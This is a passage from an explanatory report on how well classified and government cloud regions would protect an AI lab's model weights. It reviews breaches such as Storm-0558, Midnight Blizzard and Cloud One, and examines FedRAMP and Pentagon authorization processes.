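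The break-in at Microsoft in 2021 is better established. Storm-0558 had infected the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft bought in 2020. Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials after the purchase, and the group used the infected device to capture a token and get into the corporate network. There it looked for documents about how Microsoft manages its cloud and identity systems. Microsoft believes this break-in led to the later one but has no direct evidence. It still suspects that operational errors let the key out of the secure network. In April 2025, Microsoft's security chief, Charlie Bell, described routes that "we suspect the actor used," as quoted in The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (2025).

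Microsoft says it found no sign that business keys were affected, but the Board considered it unresolved whether the group had taken other keys.

Schneier argued that the key should never have been in ordinary software. Providers can keep a signing key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs tokens on request without releasing the key. A snapshot of a server's memory would then not contain the key.

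### How other providers protected their keys

In 2009, hackers broke into more than two dozen companies, including Google, in a campaign called Operation Aurora. Google later linked Storm-0558 to the group responsible. The Board found that other cloud providers had redesigned their identity systems after that campaign, while Microsoft had not done enough to update its older one.

| Provider | Keys and tokens, as described to the Board | Effect on a forger |
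|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, before the intrusion | One key signed for all consumer accounts; manual rotation, stopped in 2021 | One stolen key worked for years and on almost any mailbox |
| Google | Records issued tokens in a database and rotates keys automatically, where possible | A forged token has no matching record |
| AWS | Separate keys for each user or role; each request has its own signature | A stolen signature can't authorize a different action |
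| Oracle | Each customer has its own key pair, which signs every request | A stolen key opens one customer's account |

The Board based this comparison on briefings from the companies, and Microsoft's competitors had a reason to present themselves well. But developers outside Amazon can check much of what Amazon described, because they have to follow its signing method when they write software for its cloud. Amazon's and Oracle's classified regions probably use these designs too, since classified regions closely copy the commercial cloud. If so, a lab in one of those regions would be less exposed to this kind of theft.

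### The Board's recommendations

The Board made 25 recommendations. It wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a plan for security reforms with deadlines, and to consider putting off new features until security had improved substantially. Most of its technical advice applied to every provider:

- Rotate signing keys automatically and often, for example every month.
- Store keys in isolated systems, and limit how many customers each key covers.
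- Check tokens against a record of those the provider has actually issued.
- Log all access to keys, and keep the logs for at least two years after a key expires.
- Give customers security logs at no extra charge, and keep them for at least six months.

Each of the technical safeguards for keys and tokens was already in use at at least one major provider, so Microsoft could hardly argue that they were impractical.

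The Board also found that the government's security standards did not consistently require good handling of keys and tokens. It recommended changes to FedRAMP, the program that authorizes cloud services for federal agencies, and to the catalog of security controls behind it. An official authorization was therefore weak evidence that a provider protected its signing keys well. The Pentagon's rules for cloud services draw on the same catalog, so a lab can't take an IL6 authorization alone as proof of good key protection.

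### What Microsoft changed

In November 2023, before the Board had finished its review, Microsoft announced the company-wide Secure Future Initiative. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft planned to move its signing keys into hardened HSMs and keep them encrypted even while in use. Rob Joyce (2024), who had served on the Board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he had since seen significant effort by Microsoft to improve its foundations.

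By September 2024, Microsoft was generating, storing and automatically rotating the keys for both identity systems in HSMs, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*. Microsoft announced in *Securing our future* (April 2025) that it had also moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, which keep a program's memory encrypted while it runs. It was also moving more of its services to one standard library for checking tokens, which addresses the mail developers' mistake.

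| Date | Protection of signing keys | Entra ID tokens checked with the standard library |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Keys in HSMs, with automatic rotation | 73% |
| April 2025 | Consumer signing service on confidential machines; Entra ID's move under way | 90% |
| November 2025 | About 95% of Entra ID's signing machines moved | 94% |

Microsoft also reported in November 2025 that it had split up many types of key so that each key covers less, and that it was checking its most critical tokens against stored records. Both steps were among the Board's main recommendations, but Microsoft gave no percentages for either.

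Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), the announcement of its July 2026 progress report, gives no new figure for signing keys. It puts "cross-boundary credential isolation" at 98.7%, up from about 94% in April 2025. This measures how far Microsoft has removed credentials that an intruder could use to move from one Microsoft environment to another. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three of the program's objectives as finished and three as nearly finished, but its summary doesn't say whether protecting signing keys is among them.

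These changes deal with the failures that investigators could identify. They would make a repeat of this attack much harder, because a stolen key would now stop working sooner and fewer services would accept it for the wrong kind of account. But all the figures come from Microsoft, and high percentages can be misleading here because the attackers in 2023 needed only one old key and one service that checked tokens badly. Microsoft also doesn't know how the key was stolen, so it can't show that it has closed that route.

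### Which clouds the victims used

Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023) places the victims' accounts in the "public cloud" and adds that "No other environment was impacted." It does not define "public cloud," but Microsoft has explained elsewhere that its staff call the commercial version of Office 365 "Public Multi-Tenant." This suggests the phrase means the commercial cloud and whatever shares its systems.

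Some government mail does share them. Microsoft's most basic government version of Office 365, the Government Community Cloud (GCC), keeps data in the United States and limits access to screened staff. But GCC used the same worldwide identity system as commercial customers, according to a Directions on Microsoft (2022) article updated a few months before the intrusion. A key that opened commercial mailboxes could therefore have worked in GCC too.

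The State Department had a license meant for government agencies, so its mailboxes were probably in GCC, though neither Microsoft nor the Board says so. For a lab, a government cloud's name matters less than whether it has its own identity system.

Azure Government, a more separate cloud for unclassified work, does have its own identity system, which also hosts identities for GCC High, a stricter version of Office 365. Users sign in at an address ending in .us instead of .com, and Microsoft says tokens from different clouds are not interchangeable. But customers can set up an application in Azure Government to accept sign-ins from the public identity system, according to Microsoft guidance reproduced in kurtsh (2025). This weakens the separation, because someone with a forged public token might then get into an application on government servers.

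Microsoft's documentation doesn't prove that Azure Government would have rejected the stolen key, because the company also said that consumer and business keys should be valid only in their own systems, and in 2023 that proved false in practice. The better evidence is that Microsoft searched its logs for the stolen key's signature and reported no victims outside the public cloud.

### Would the key have worked in a classified region?

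The stolen key almost certainly would not have opened anything in a classified region. This is an inference from how the regions are built, because no public investigation has tested it and the Board's report doesn't discuss classified regions.

| Cloud | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook.com and commercial business mail | Attackers used the key here | |
| GCC | Shared the commercial identity system | State's mailboxes were here |
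| Azure Government | Separate identity system; Microsoft reported no victims | It would have rejected the key |
| Secret and Top Secret regions | No route from the internet; Azure Government Secret has its own copy of the identity system | The key would have been useless here |

The network would be the first obstacle to a similar attack on a Secret region. Storm-0558 sent its forged tokens over the internet, but here it would have needed a computer on SIPRNet or another approved connection. A few hackers with rented servers could not easily get that access, though a state agency that had recruited an insider might.

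Even then, the region's services would have had to accept the key. The mail flaw was dangerous because the consumer and business public keys were available at the same address. A region for classified work has no personal Outlook.com accounts, so it has no reason to accept consumer keys. It also can't download Microsoft's list of public keys from the internet. The region could have accepted the consumer key only if someone had carried that list in, perhaps as part of a copied configuration. This is unlikely, but outsiders can't rule it out without a list of the keys the region accepts.

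Microsoft's classified regions run much the same code as its commercial cloud, so the faulty 2022 change to the mail system may have reached them. The missing check would have done no harm while a region accepted only one set of keys, but it could have become dangerous if the region had later begun accepting keys from a second source, such as a partner agency's identity system.

An attacker who wanted a lab's weights would do better to steal one of the region's own signing keys. The attacker would still need access to the region's network, but could then impersonate the lab's engineers as easily as Storm-0558 impersonated diplomats.

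Such a key might leak in a crash dump. Microsoft's theory that the 2016 key leaked this way remains unproven, but the company has since acknowledged that its old procedures did not forbid staff from moving crash dumps out of the secure signing environment. Its current procedures do. In a classified region, the rules on classified material should also prevent this, but the provider's uncleared engineers can't easily help fix a crash without seeing what was in the machine's memory. A lab should ask the provider whether any diagnostic files leave the region, and who checks them for keys first.

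## Other failures at providers, and which of them isolation would have stopped

A classified region would have stopped most of the other serious failures at cloud providers since 2023, at least in the form they took. The attackers usually came in over the internet, or could have, and a classified region isn't connected to it. Isolation would have helped less against stolen source code, a hostile tenant in the same region or weak software that the customer runs itself. Nearly all the public cases involve Microsoft, partly because many governments use its mail and identity systems, so the cases are weaker evidence about Amazon, Google and Oracle.

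### Midnight Blizzard and Microsoft's own email

In late November 2023, the Russian state group behind the SolarWinds backdoor, which Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, began a password spray against Microsoft, trying a few common passwords on many accounts. It got into an old test account that had permission to open some of the company's own mailboxes. The group copied emails and documents from senior executives and from security and legal staff. At first it was apparently looking for what Microsoft knew about the group.

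The failure was in Microsoft's office systems, and the attackers didn't need a flaw in any product that customers rent. Microsoft's security team detected them on January 12, 2024. A week later, Microsoft (2024) announced that it had no evidence of access to source code, production systems or customers' environments. In March, it corrected this and said the group had used information from the stolen mail to get into some source code repositories and internal systems. Microsoft still had no evidence that the group had compromised the systems it hosts for customers. The attackers had also tried as many as ten times more password sprays in February than in January.

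Some of the secrets in the stolen mail belonged to customers, who had emailed them to Microsoft. CISA's emergency directive *ED 24-02* required affected civilian agencies to reset any exposed credentials by April 30, 2024, and to work out what else the emails had revealed.

None of these passwords would have let the group into a classified region from Russia. The source code is more worrying. If the group found a flaw by studying it, that flaw might also be exploitable in a classified region with the help of an accomplice on SIPRNet. Microsoft has not publicly named the repositories, so a lab can't tell whether they included the code that isolates customers from each other.

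A lab in a classified region would still use ordinary email to discuss contracts, staffing and faults with its provider. Someone reading the provider's email could learn who the cleared operators are and how the lab has arranged its servers.

### An identity flaw that crossed between customers

Each organization that uses Microsoft's Entra ID has its own tenant, a separate directory of users, administrators and permissions. In July 2025, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found that he could use his own test tenant to enter almost any other tenant as its top administrator. He described the flaw that September in *One Token to rule them all*, after Microsoft had fixed it and assigned it CVE-2025-55241.

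The attack relied on a type of token that Microsoft's services use when they act for a user:

1. When Microsoft's mail service needs to look something up in the directory for an employee, Entra ID gives it a signed "Actor token" that works for 24 hours.
2. The mail service writes a second token that names the employee, and puts the Actor token inside it. Nobody signs this outer token, so whoever holds the Actor token can write any name there.
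3. The mail service sends the package to the directory. An old programming interface, Azure AD Graph, should then have checked that the Actor token came from the same tenant as the named user, but it didn't.

Mollema discovered the missing check while preparing a conference talk. He changed the tenant number in the outer token to that of another of his test tenants and expected a refusal. He got an error that the user did not exist there, which meant the token itself had been accepted. When he entered the number of a real user, he received the data he had requested.

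An attacker would have needed only the tenant's number, which is public, and the number of one user. Microsoft issues user numbers in sequence, so Mollema estimated that an attacker could guess one in minutes to hours. Guest accounts offered a faster way. When a company invites an outside consultant into its tenant, the guest account stores the number of the consultant's account in their home tenant. An attacker could read that number, use it to enter the home tenant and repeat the process there. Mollema estimated that someone could have gathered, within minutes, enough information to take over most of the world's tenants.

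Stricter sign-in rules would not have protected a customer, because Actor tokens bypass them. Reading the directory left no logs in the victim's tenant. Changes were usually logged, but they looked like the work of a genuine administrator, except that the entry also included the name of a Microsoft service such as Exchange. An attacker impersonating a top administrator could also have granted themselves rights over everything the organization runs in Azure, including servers that held a lab's weights.

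Mollema reported the flaw on July 14, and Microsoft had fixed it worldwide by July 17. Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal records. Customers couldn't confirm this because the old interface gave them no log of requests.

Azure Government and Microsoft's other "national clouds" may have been safer. Mollema had no account in one, so he could not test the attack there. He thought an attack from the public cloud would probably have failed, because national clouds sign tokens with their own keys. But he thought the attack would likely have worked between two tenants of the same national cloud, though he said this was speculation.

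The same reasoning applies to a Secret region. Separate keys would have kept out everyone with an ordinary Azure account, but probably not an attacker who controlled another tenant in the region. Someone who broke into another agency could therefore have gone on to break into a lab, a risk that a lab's own air-gapped site avoids because it has no other tenants.

### Engineers in China, and the escorts who typed for them

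In July 2025, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems for nearly a decade. The department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens, US nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft responded to this requirement by pairing its foreign engineers with "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who entered the commands for them.

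An engineer in China would open a ticket, for example to update a firewall or install a bug fix. An escort in the United States would pick it up and join the engineer on a video call on Microsoft Teams. The engineer sent the commands, and the escort pasted them into the government cloud.

The escorts often couldn't judge what they were pasting. Insight Global, a contractor that supplied some of them, advertised the job at a starting wage of $18 an hour. Applicants needed a Secret clearance, but technical skills were only "highly preferred". The contractor's team of about 50 escorts dealt with Microsoft's engineers in China hundreds of times a month. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said escorts would have no idea if a script with a harmless name did something malicious.

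Microsoft said that its global staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that it reviewed requests and checked code automatically. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the system, said the training and audit logs kept the remaining risk minimal. No attack by this route has become public. But a log only helps if someone who understands the commands reads it in time, and a person with that skill could have done the work without the engineer in China. Indy Crowley, who negotiated with federal officials for Microsoft, said that Pentagon officials had raised the idea of hiring US citizens to run their cloud, and that Microsoft rejected it as too expensive.

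The weakness was in the provider's own staffing, which customers couldn't see. DISA accepted Microsoft's 125-page security plan of February 2025. According to a copy obtained by ProPublica, the plan said that screened operators escorted "non-screened personnel" but didn't mention that those people could be foreigners working abroad.

The arrangement covered systems at Impact Levels 4 and 5, which hold sensitive unclassified data. DISA confirmed the use of escorts only in "select unclassified environments". ProPublica found that Microsoft used a similar system in its Government Community Cloud, whose customers included the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and parts of the Environmental Protection Agency.

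Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers on Defense Department clouds the same month. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then sent the company a "letter of concern" about a "breach of trust" and opened an investigation into whether any of the engineers had harmed national security, ProPublica reported. In September, the Pentagon changed its cloud rules to limit foreign support staff to people from "non-adversarial countries" and require escorts who are qualified in the technology, according to ProPublica. Providers must also log who gave each command and who typed it. A law signed in December 2025 bars anyone based in China or another adversarial country from accessing the Pentagon's cloud systems, ProPublica reported. These rules don't help a lab in the ordinary commercial cloud, so it would have to negotiate its own limits on where support staff work.

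A classified region would have blocked the arrangement that ProPublica described, because nobody can paste commands from a Teams call into a system with no internet connection. But Microsoft found a way around the citizenship rule for the lower levels, which had also looked strict, and a cleared operator could still type in commands that an engineer dictates by phone. A lab should ask its provider whether this ever happens and where those engineers are.

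### The Azure flaws of autumn 2026

On November 18, 2026, Microsoft identified a flaw in Azure API Management that could give outsiders access to some of its management functions. The service is a gateway that checks each request to an organization's internal programs before passing it on, and it often has to hold the credentials for those programs to do this. Attackers used the flaw to steal such credentials, according to Zorz (2026), in *Azure API Management vulnerability exploited to steal customers' secrets*. The victims included the Norwegian energy companies Equinor and Skagerak Energi.

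CESNET, which runs the Czech Republic's academic network, describes the Azure API Management flaw in *Microsoft fixes an actively exploited vulnerability in Azure API Management*. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity because an attacker could manage a customer's gateway and its secrets without signing in.

The faulty software was Microsoft's, but customers' settings affected how much they lost. Microsoft said the exposed customers were on its older "Classic" plans and either lacked the recommended network protection or kept secrets in the gateway instead of in Azure's separate vault. Norway's National Security Authority, however, advised everyone who used the service to assume their secrets had been stolen.

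Microsoft fixed the vulnerability on November 19, and customers did not have to install anything. But the fix didn't cancel credentials that attackers had already copied. Someone with a stolen database password could keep using it, without going through the gateway again, until the customer changed it.

An attacker on the internet could not have reached the same gateway inside a classified region. A tenant, or someone controlling a compromised computer on SIPRNet, perhaps could have, and might have had longer to try, because a disconnected region would probably have waited longer for a fix. In the commercial cloud, Microsoft had one running a day after it identified the flaw.

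In September, Microsoft fixed a flaw with the maximum CVSS severity score of 10.0 in Azure AI Foundry, its service for building and running AI applications. An attacker could have used the flaw over the network to gain extra privileges, but nobody had observed this happening, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Patches CVSS 10.0 Azure AI Foundry Flaw Enabling Unauthorized Privilege Escalation* (2026).

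The number of security patches is becoming a problem for isolated regions too. Microsoft's November update fixed roughly 1,090 flaws in Windows, Office, Azure and its other products (Otto, 2026, *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday*). Many of these flaws are irrelevant to a classified region, but staff have to bring the fixes for the rest into the region.

### Cloud One

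The Air Force started Cloud One in 2017 as a shared platform for its software, on computing rented from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Scores of applications run there. Some handle pay and aircraft maintenance, one combines air defense radar data from across North America, and another tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 sites. The Air Force hires an integrator, a contractor that assembles other companies' products into one system, to run the program. The first was SAIC, and the current one is Leidos.

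Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that hackers had broken into Cloud One, a US Air Force computing platform. The Straits Times carried the report on November 27 as *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026). Two of the three sources said the breach was discovered within the previous month or so, during work on an upgrade. A source quoted by the Associated Press in ABC News' *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026) said the intrusion dated from early 2026. If both accounts are right, the hackers may have gone unnoticed for more than half a year.

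One of Reuters' sources said the intruders had used a software flaw to reach the control plane, which the source compared to a universal remote. With that access, they could in theory have checked which military aircraft were ready to fly or tracked shipments of spare parts. It is unclear whether they did. Reuters could not establish who the intruders were, which flaw they used or whether they took any data.

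The response disrupted the Air Force's work. Officials paused moving more applications to Cloud One and removed some users' administrator rights. They also blocked updates to applications already on the platform, so staff could not install fixes just as the technology industry disclosed a new batch of serious flaws.

The Associated Press's single anonymous source called the breach a "minor nuisance" and said it had not affected any classified or mission-critical system. This reassurance fits poorly with the disruption and with investigators having called in Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, to assess the damage. However, no report contradicts the statement about classified systems.

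Taylar Rajic of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, was not reassured. She told Minadeo (2026), in *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach*, that logistics and personnel data are useful to an adversary too. She also asked how well the Pentagon protects its classified systems if hackers could get into Cloud One so easily. Her first point is sound, but the second goes beyond the evidence, because nobody has shown that the classified systems share Cloud One's weakness.

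The hackers seem to have reached Cloud One's own control plane, the management software that the Air Force and its contractors put on top of the four rented clouds. Each provider has a separate control plane underneath, and no report describes a break-in there. The breach is therefore not evidence that Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Oracle failed, but it doesn't rule out a failure by one of them, because the flaw remains unidentified. Microsoft declined to comment to Minadeo, and the other three did not reply before publication.

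Reports also differ on which integrator was in charge. Reuters reports that Leidos took over in 2025, while a Leidos spokesperson told Minadeo that it did so in May, under a contract worth $454.9 million. The company should know its own start date, and if it is right, SAIC was still the prime contractor when the hackers got in.

A disconnected region would have kept the hackers out if they came over the internet, but nobody has reported how they first connected. The customer's management software would have had the same flaw in any region, and an insider or an infected computer on the government's network could have exploited it. A lab that combined several regions or providers would probably want one console to manage them all, and would have to secure that console itself, as it would at its own air-gapped site.

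Monitoring would also be the lab's job. Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's chief software officer until 2021, told Minadeo that the service had no way to track the incident properly. He has criticized the Air Force since he resigned, but the long delay before anyone noticed the incident supports his claim. In 2023, Cloud One's leaders had boasted of a "100% success rate" against attempted break-ins, but that rate could include only the attempts that were detected.

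### SharePoint servers that customers ran themselves

A system on the customer's own premises is still exposed to its supplier's mistakes. In July 2025, attackers broke into hundreds of servers on which customers ran SharePoint, Microsoft's program for storing and sharing documents. SharePoint Online, which Microsoft hosts in its cloud, was not vulnerable.

The attackers could run their own code on a server without signing in. Microsoft had tried to fix closely related flaws on July 8, but the attackers got around the fix, and Microsoft issued emergency updates later that month. It attributed some of the attacks to two Chinese state groups and others to a China-based group that used the access to install ransomware.

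Installing the update did not always keep the attackers out. On many servers, they had copied the cryptographic keys that SharePoint uses to recognize its own data, and they could use those keys to get back into an updated server until its owner replaced the keys. Similarly, stolen API Management credentials still worked after Microsoft's fix.

The National Nuclear Security Administration was reportedly among the victims. Its parent, the Energy Department, said the damage was minimal partly because the department used Microsoft's cloud widely. In this case, customers who let Microsoft run the software did better than those who ran it themselves.

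These servers were on-premises but not air-gapped, so the attackers could reach them over the internet. Behind an air gap, the servers would still have had the flaw, but the attackers could not have sent them anything. A lab that builds its own site gets this protection by disconnecting the site from the internet, and owning the machines adds little to it. A site that only trains and runs models would also hardly need SharePoint.

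### The cases against the layers of separation

For each case, the table covers three layers that a classified region separates from the commercial cloud. The entries are judgments about how each attack would have gone, since nobody has tested these attacks in a real region. The table includes Storm-0558 and SolarWinds for comparison.

| Case | What failed | No internet connection | Separate identity system | Cleared staff | What stays exposed |
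|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-0558 | Provider's signing key and token checks | Stops it | Almost certainly stops it | No effect | The region's own keys |
| SolarWinds | Supplier's build system | Stops outside commands, not the update | No effect | No effect | The update route |
| Midnight Blizzard | Provider's office accounts | Stops use of stolen passwords | Stops it | No effect | Stolen source code; email with the provider |
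| CVE-2025-55241 | Provider's identity system | Stops outsiders | Probably stops outsiders | No effect | Other tenants in the region |
| Digital escorts | Provider's staffing | Stops remote sessions | No effect | Stops it, if the provider follows the rule | Operators who take dictation |
| Azure API Management | Provider's service | Stops outsiders | No effect | No effect | The same flaw until the fix arrives |
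| Cloud One | Apparently the customer's platform | Unknown | Unknown | No effect | The customer's own management software |
| SharePoint | Vendor's software on customers' servers | Stops it | No effect | No effect | The same flaw, for anyone on the internal network |

Most of the protection in these cases comes from cutting the internet connection, which a lab's own air-gapped site would also do. The separate identity system matters mainly in a rented region, as a second barrier if someone gets onto the network. Clearances help in only one of the eight cases, but that count somewhat understates their value, because none of the cases involves a provider's employee stealing a customer's data.

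### Failures that may never become public

Every case in the table happened in a commercial or unclassified system, or in one not reported to be classified. Classified regions may be safer, or they may fail without the public hearing about it.

The cases above became public through channels that mostly wouldn't exist for a classified region. Microsoft had many customers to warn about Midnight Blizzard and the API Management flaw. Mollema could test Entra ID from his own account and publish what he found. ProPublica interviewed escorts who worked on unclassified systems. In a classified region, the customers are agencies and cleared contractors, independent researchers can't get in, and the details of a breach would probably be classified.

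Official channels have the same gap. CISA can order civilian agencies to respond to a threat, and it published its directive on Midnight Blizzard. By law, such directives don't apply to national security systems or to systems run by the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. The Trump administration has since disbanded the Cyber Safety Review Board, which produced the detailed public account of Storm-0558.

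The public now learns about breaches of even unclassified government systems mostly from anonymous sources. The Air Force would not comment on Cloud One's security. In the same week, an unnamed source confirmed that hackers had compromised a CIA system for analyzing publicly available information, but said that no classified information was affected (Backus and Miller, 2026, *CIA hacked in cybersecurity breech*). It is not clear who was responsible or how they got in, and there is no evidence so far that a cloud provider was involved.

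The absence of reported breaches in classified regions is weak evidence that a lab's weights would be safe there. The thefts by Manning, Snowden and Teixeira became known because the documents appeared in public. A state that copied a lab's weights would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret, and the provider and the government might not be free to disclose it.

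## How a customer can check a provider's security

A lab that rents space in a classified region can't inspect the provider's control plane or see where the provider keeps its signing keys, so it has to rely on government assessments and the provider's contractual promises. A government authorization is good evidence that someone outside the company has tested the service, but weaker evidence that the service is secure. Officials have approved cloud services without seeing everything they asked for, and others have relied on such approvals without reading the evidence.

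### FedRAMP

The government created FedRAMP in 2011 so that federal agencies would not each have to vet the same cloud product. A cloud provider hires a private firm, accredited as a third-party assessment organization, to test its service against a list of security controls. FedRAMP's staff review the results and make them available to other agencies. Under the older version of the process, the assessor returns every year and the provider scans for vulnerabilities every month.

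FedRAMP rewrote its rules in 2026, and they become mandatory for everyone on January 1, 2027, according to its *Propelling Change* (2026). It now calls its approval a "certification" because, according to its *What's Changing in 2026*, too many people inside and outside government believed an "authorization" meant that the whole government accepted the risk. Providers also get more freedom to set their own requirements. They no longer file plans for fixing known weaknesses, since most of those plans were a way of living with a weakness for a long time. Instead, they list the weaknesses they have accepted, and that list would be one of the most useful documents for a lab to read.

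FedRAMP's *Certification Data Sharing* (2026) requires providers to share their certification data with "all necessary parties" through an online trust center. A lab that isn't buying for an agency should ask whether the provider counts it as a necessary party.

FedRAMP's standards don't cover classified information, so a certification applies only to the unclassified version of a provider's cloud. A lab can still learn something from it about a Secret region, because the region is a close copy of the unclassified version.

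### The Pentagon's provisional authorization

For a Secret region, DISA grants a provisional authorization at IL6. The authorization applies to one cloud service and not to the whole company. DISA's *DoD Cloud Authorization Process* (2024) sets out the steps:

1. A Defense Department office that wants the service sponsors it and lends at least two analysts to the review.
2. The provider submits its security plan and diagrams of how the system is built and how data moves through it.
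3. A private assessor tests the service and writes a report.
4. DISA and the sponsor's analysts check the report against the evidence, and the provider fixes problems and has them retested.
5. A DISA official decides whether to authorize the service, and sets conditions and an expiry date.

If an IL6 region is in the provider's own buildings, DISA validates the report together with DCSA, the agency that clears contractors. Afterward, the provider submits vulnerability scans every month and has a new assessment every year. It has 30 days to deal with a serious flaw and 90 or 180 days for less serious ones. Even 30 days is a long time if a capable state wants the weights.

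In addition to DISA's approval, each Defense Department office that uses the service must read the evidence, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable for its own data, and issue its own authorization. These offices can request the whole file from DISA.

A private tenant, such as an AI lab, probably can't check a provider's security directly. The Defense Information Systems Agency defines the customers with the right to do so as Defense Department users, and its catalog of authorized services is on a website that requires a department ID card. A lab would have to get the security documents from the provider or from an agency it works for, and its staff would need clearances to read any classified parts.

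### ICD 503

Intelligence Community Directive 503, issued in 2008, covers Top Secret regions. It makes a designated official at each agency responsible for accepting a system's risks and encourages agencies to reuse each other's assessments. The public record doesn't show who tested Amazon's or Microsoft's Top Secret regions, what they tested, or what conditions the officials attached to their approval.

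An outsider can therefore conclude from an ICD 503 accreditation only that officials with access to the evidence accepted the risk for their own data. A lab might not accept the same risk. A lab working with an intelligence agency could ask it to let a cleared employee read the file, but the agency could refuse.

### How GCC High won approval

In December 2024, FedRAMP approved Microsoft's GCC High, the stricter government version of Office 365, although FedRAMP's reviewers could not vouch for the product's security. ProPublica reported this in March 2026, based on internal memos, emails and meeting minutes, and on interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

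The Justice Department approved Microsoft's GCC High in early 2020, after a private assessor and the department itself had reviewed it. When the file reached FedRAMP that April, FedRAMP's reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing how data moves between servers and where it is encrypted. Without the diagrams, the reviewers couldn't tell whether an intruder could read messages in transit. Members of the team said Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail. Microsoft objected that the request was too difficult, so FedRAMP asked it to start with email alone. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper that still didn't show where encryption and decryption happened.

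Coalfire and Kratos, two assessors Microsoft had hired, privately told FedRAMP that they couldn't get complete information either, according to a former reviewer. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to raise concerns privately because it knew they might not criticize a paying client in an official report.

In October 2023, after 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP ended its review and told Microsoft it would have to start over. Microsoft and the Justice Department objected. A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024 with a new team, which set aside the argument about diagrams and got through two of the product's many services. The team found fundamental problems in how Microsoft scanned for and fixed vulnerabilities, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture." FedRAMP approved the product anyway, largely because agencies were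 already using it, and added a report warning of unknown risks.

Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided comprehensive documentation, had met the conditions attached to the approval, and had never received the 2024 findings. It also said FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams. Kratos denied that it would ever sign off on a product it couldn't fully vet. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, did not answer questions about GCC High. It said the program's role was "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure agencies have the information to decide.

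Microsoft may be right about the diagrams, but the 2024 team reached its conclusion without them. The General Services Administration's answer matters more to a lab, because if FedRAMP's job is only to check that the documents are complete, the customer has to judge their contents. A 2024 White House memo said FedRAMP should have the expertise to check providers' security claims itself, but ProPublica reports that the program now has about two dozen employees and its smallest budget in a decade, $10 million.

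The approval process also didn't reveal who maintained the system. A Justice Department employee said officials there learned from ProPublica's earlier reporting that engineers in China had worked on GCC High. Microsoft says it told Justice officials about the engineers before 2020, but acknowledges that its written security plan didn't mention them.

GCC High holds unclassified data, and no similar account of a classified region exists. The program had also authorized GCC, the cheaper version, which ProPublica says the Storm-0558 hackers entered in 2023.

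### What auditors found

Customers don't always read the evidence even when they have a right to it. *Audit of the DoD's Compliance with Security Requirements* (2023), by the Defense Department's inspector general, examined five Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps cloud systems that ran on authorized commercial services. None of the five officials who had approved the systems could show that they had reviewed all the required documents about those services.

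All five officials had assumed that the FedRAMP and DISA approvals sufficiently addressed the risk. The Army's official didn't know that the review was required, and the Marine Corps' official had never asked for the documents. If the officials had reviewed the documents, they would have learned that the three commercial services had significant unfixed vulnerabilities, including some that could let an attacker bypass sign-in checks or gain extra privileges. The public version of the audit redacts the number of vulnerabilities.

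The sample was small and not random, and the systems apparently held only unclassified data. Still, the inspector general thought the problem could exist throughout the department.

One of the five systems was Cloud One, the Air Force platform that hackers have since broken into. The Army and Navy agreed to redo their reviews, and DISA agreed to keep working with FedRAMP to make providers fix flaws or document why the risk was low. The Air Force agreed to update its guidance but didn't say whether it would review its two systems again. DoD OIG still lists that recommendation as open. No published source links the missing review to the break-in, which seems to have gone through the Air Force's own management software.

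In 2024, GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported that nine agencies were using cloud services without a FedRAMP authorization. The White House budget office has since set up monitoring that GAO says meets its recommendation.

In these cases, people treated someone else's security review as sufficient. FedRAMP leaves the decision about risk to the agencies, and Microsoft also says that final acceptance rests with them. But the five officials in the 2023 audit thought FedRAMP and DISA had already dealt with the risk. In the GCC High dispute, Microsoft's representative argued that FedRAMP should accept what the assessor and the Justice Department had found. A lab that treats an IL6 authorization as proof of security would make the same mistake as the five officials.

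### The end of the Cyber Safety Review Board

An outside investigation after a break-in can reveal what an authorization missed. The Cyber Safety Review Board did this for Storm-0558, but President Trump dismissed all 15 of its members in January 2025, according to Krebs on Security (2025). SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* quotes the memo ending their terms, which cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources." The Board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, the Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies, and never published a report on them.

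Nothing appears to have replaced the Board. In September 2025, *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) described it as at a fork in the road. Senators including Mark Warner have asked the Department of Homeland Security to bring it back (Barnabi, *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump*).

The Board couldn't force anyone to testify, but its questions led Microsoft to correct its public explanation of the stolen key. After the next break-in at a provider, customers will probably depend on the provider's own account and whatever journalists and independent researchers can find out. CISA and the inspectors general can still investigate, but they don't have to publish a full history of what went wrong. Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* (2025) argues that Congress also loses information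 it needs for oversight. If the break-in happened in a classified region, a lab might learn the cause only if its contract required the provider to explain it.

### What a lab should ask for

The table lists what a lab should ask for before it moves any weights, along with a past failure that justifies each request. The last column is a judgment about what a large customer could plausibly negotiate.

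| Request | Failure behind it | Who can obtain it |
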